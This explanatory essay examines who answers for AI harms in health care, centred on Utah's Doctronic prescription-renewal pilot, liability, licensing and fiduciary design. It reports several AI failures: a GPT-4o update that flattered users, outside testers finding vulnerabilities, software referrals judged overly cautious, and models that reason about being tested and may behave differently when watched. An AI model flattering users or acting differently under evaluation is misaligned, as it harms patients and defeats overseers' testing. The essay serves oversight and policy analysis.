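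The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a three-phase pilot in which doctors check less of the software's work as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
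| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals, and the office has to approve the move. Even so, 250 renewals could easily miss rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of the 250 was.

The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and birth control, but no controlled substances or injectables. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office declined to require access to each patient's full medical record, partly because the list left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposed requiring current laboratory results on file before the software renews certain blood thinners, so the list did include drugs for which a doctor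 would want more than the patient's answers. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

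In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The doctors also found 31 percent of the software's referrals overly cautious, which the office welcomed in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

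About three months in, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients. At seven months, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The lack of reported serious incidents therefore reflects the software and the doctors working together, and doesn't show how safe the software would be alone. The agreement requires doctors to review all phase 2 cases, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 percent.

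The first term ended in October 2026. In late October, the office's FAQ still described any continuation as a decision the office would have to make.

### Who answers for a bad refill

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI system to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. But a liability policy only pays what the insured party owes. If Ruth sued over a bad renewal, a court would first have to decide whether the company owed her a doctor's standard of care, and having a policy doesn't settle that question.

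Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who is on Utah's advisory group on AI in health care, says courts haven't decided whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor would, mostly because nobody has asked them to (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

However, in May 2026 the state found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, Ruth's cap would have been $200 unless she renewed more than 50 prescriptions in six months. A court might have refused to enforce these terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), for example, California's highest court struck down a liability release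 that a hospital had required a patient to sign. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver, and its FAQ now says that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

Every renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the FAQ describes as an accountable practitioner behind the order. But under the agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a clinician who only serves as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient directly. This exemption probably doesn't cover a doctor's review of renewals in phase 1, because she is doing more than serving as the named prescriber. It will matter more if the software starts sending out renewals on its own. In that case Ruth could still sue, but the doctor named on her prescription would have little reason to worry about losing her licence over it.

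Insurance could still make the software safer, because an insurer that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to look for them. It can require tests, exclude risky drugs, or charge more after an accident. But the insurer has less reason to do this when fewer injured patients make a claim.

Suppose the software handles a million renewals a year, seriously injures one patient in 100,000, and each successful claim costs $500,000. If all ten injured patients claimed, the insurer would pay $5 million, or $5 per renewal, which is more than Doctronic charges. If only 2.5 percent claimed, as with negligent injuries in Utah and Colorado, the cost would fall to about 12 cents per renewal. The premium would then give the company little reason to prevent injuries.

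Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry insurance against AI-related malpractice or to self-insure, which makes it more likely that a patient who wins in court gets paid. A self-insured company can pay only what it has, however, and Character.AI's users may face the same limit.

### Licensing software as a clinician

Utah is considering whether to license AI systems much as it licenses doctors, one of four models under study listed in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. Under this model, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* that AI needs a licensing framework. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of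 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it.

Doctors must pass an examination to be licensed. A written exam would show little about software, since language models were already reaching passing scores on questions from the American medical licensing exam by 2023. Examiners can assume that a person who passes also has ordinary abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has stopped eating bread, but they can't assume this about software. A better exam would run the software through thousands of conversations with simulated patients, some of whom hide the important fact.

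A licence could also limit the software's scope, and such limits are easier to enforce on software than on people. Doctronic's system can be built to reject any drug that isn't on its list, and a pharmacist can check. But Mello warns of scope creep, in which approval of one use soon leads to many more. Less than a year after announcing the Doctronic pilot, Utah allowed Nolla Health's software to prescribe acne creams to patients without an earlier prescription, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. The state had also asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no natural scope, so a licensing board would have trouble defining what it was licensing.

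Utah's phases provide supervised practice, but for software, that supervision tests a particular version. A company can replace its model overnight, whereas a resident who has handled 250 cases well is still the same person in the next case. The licence would therefore have to apply to one version, with new tests after each significant change. Renewal would be more frequent than it is for doctors, and companies would have a reason to put off improvements.

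Utah already has something like a suspension for Nolla and other pilots that start new treatments. A company running one of these pilots must report a severe injury to the state within 24 hours, and a doctor must then review every case again.

### What software loses when it loses a licence

A nurse who loses her licence loses her livelihood. Software has no livelihood, so the threat of revocation can deter only the company behind it, which in Doctronic's case would lose its revenue.

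Revocation also protects patients by keeping a dangerous practitioner away from them, and this works on software whether or not losing a licence matters to it. In some ways it works better, because software can't quietly move to another state and look for work, as a person can. But the company could relaunch the same model under a new name, so a board would need to license the company and the model, not just the product.

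A regulator might also hope to correct AI systems instead of deterring them, since a single fix reaches every copy of a system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and go along with their doubts and anger. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update within days.

That failure was easy to see, but most failures to protect someone are not. Deterrence, when it works, prevents even the first failure, while correction starts only after somebody notices one. If each failure has a 1 percent chance of being noticed, an average of 100 people will experience one by the time anybody notices. A chatbot that held 100,000 conversations a day and failed someone in danger once in every 10,000 would reach its hundredth failure in ten days.

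Engineers can look for failures in an AI system before any real person uses it, which nobody can do with a nurse. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, they would need to simulate about 30,000. This is cheap for a large company, but it works only if the simulated users resemble real ones. Someone also has to pay for the tests and delay the release if they go badly. Correcting failures therefore still depends on deterrence, but of the company rather than the system.

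### Designing for loyalty

A company that owes its users a duty of loyalty would have to build a system that fulfils it. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman proposed a way to do this in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Their procedure is for organisations that use AI to carry out fiduciary duties, and the organisation still owes the duty. Applied to a chatbot that a clinic offers the man with the weekend plan, it would go roughly like this:

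1. **Understand the context.** The designer finds out what the system is for and which duties apply. A mental health clinic's chatbot has to meet expectations that a shopping assistant doesn't.
2. **Identify the principals.** These are the people the system must serve. Here the principal is the man, even though the clinic pays the bill.
3. **Assess their best interests.** What he asks for is evidence of his interests, but so is the fact that he has a wife at home and has been sleeping badly. How long he keeps chatting is poor evidence.
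4. **Be loyal to those interests.** The system should pursue them without letting the clinic's or the developer's interests compete with them. If the developer trained it to keep people talking, it fails here.
5. **Be careful.** The system has to be competent enough for what is at stake, which in this case means it must recognise a suicide plan and reach someone who can help.

The third step is the hardest. The man's interests on Thursday night are not what he says they are, but a designer who decides in advance what is good for all users may override people who know what they want. A system that serves thousands of people also has to weigh their interests against each other, for example when it sends more alerts than the clinic's staff can answer.

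Auditors could check the fourth step by changing the company's interests while keeping the user's the same. They could tell one copy of the system that a therapy app pays the company for recommendations, tell another copy nothing about payment, and send both the same messages from a lonely user. If only the first copy recommends the app, the system is disloyal. This test is easier than proving what a company intended, but it would miss a bias that training had put into both copies.

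Another test, in John Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), measured whether language models can recognise disloyalty, using questions about fiduciary obligations built from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time got 78 percent right, while a model from 2020 got 27 percent, which was worse than guessing. Today's models would probably do much better. But a system can know what loyalty requires without being loyal, as a dishonest trustee does. Galoob and Leib's conditions concern how a person's interests shape a decision, which questions about court opinions don't test.

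### Trained character

Developers try to train something like the nurse's kindness and habits into their models, and some publish documents that describe the behaviour they want.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should care about users' long-term well-being and avoid encouraging dependence that users wouldn't want on reflection. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services even if the business that deployed it has given other instructions. It also shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The constitution doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says the company's models should not encourage or enable self-harm, and should respond supportively and urge the user to seek help.

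Trained character has a big advantage over the threat of punishment, because it doesn't depend on misconduct being discovered. It also doesn't weaken with fatigue. But training can fail in ways that developers don't notice, and a tendency to agree with users can override a tendency to protect them.

Developers measure how well models follow these documents by sending them difficult messages and grading the replies, often with another model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the model probably fails less often in ordinary use, but the company also set the standard and graded the replies itself.

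Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues did a more independent check in *SpecEval* (2025). They turned published guidelines into more than 100 statements about behaviour, wrote prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Because the developers' own models were the judges, a company would find it hard to argue that the judging was biased against it.

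Tests like these can mislead when the subject acts differently for an inspector. The indifferent nurse could write "breathing checked" on the chart because an inspector would see it. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that some models reason about whether they are being tested, and that this can change how they behave. A model that protects people better when it suspects a test would look safer in tests than it is.

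If a model falls short of the character its company describes, the published description alone gives the user no claim against anyone, and the company can rewrite it. A regulator might argue that the company misled consumers by advertising a character its model didn't have, but a statement of aspirations is weak evidence of deception. California has gone further on catastrophic risks with SB 53, which lets the state seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A legislature could set a similar penalty for breaking promises about users in crisis, though companies might then promise less.

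Publishing the documents still helps users, because outsiders then know what to test. With the Model Spec, a critic can show that a reply broke the company's own rule, instead of only saying that the reply was bad.

### Making the system a legal person

The most direct way to hold an AI system to duties would be to make it a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Companies are already legal persons, though they have no feelings. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the EU later extended product liability to software instead. Since 2024, a Utah law has barred government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI, so Doctronic's system can renew Ruth's prescription but can't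 be the defendant if she sues.

Suing an AI system would be pointless unless it owned something that a court could seize. Maritime law offers a comparison, because a claimant can have a ship arrested and sold to pay for the damage it caused, and ships are valuable. A language model's owner could instead put money into a fund in the system's name. But if the fund held $100,000 and the system caused $5 million in harm, the system's legal personhood might shield the owner from paying the rest, leaving the victims with the fund while the owner kept the profits.

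*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues for giving some AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose and a reason to cooperate with people. This might work for a system that had goals of its own and needed property to pursue them. But a chatbot that doesn't care about the money in its fund would have no new reason to protect the man with the weekend plan. If the purpose is only to pay victims, Utah's insurance requirement does that without making the AI a legal person, as long as the policy is large enough and a court finds the company liable.
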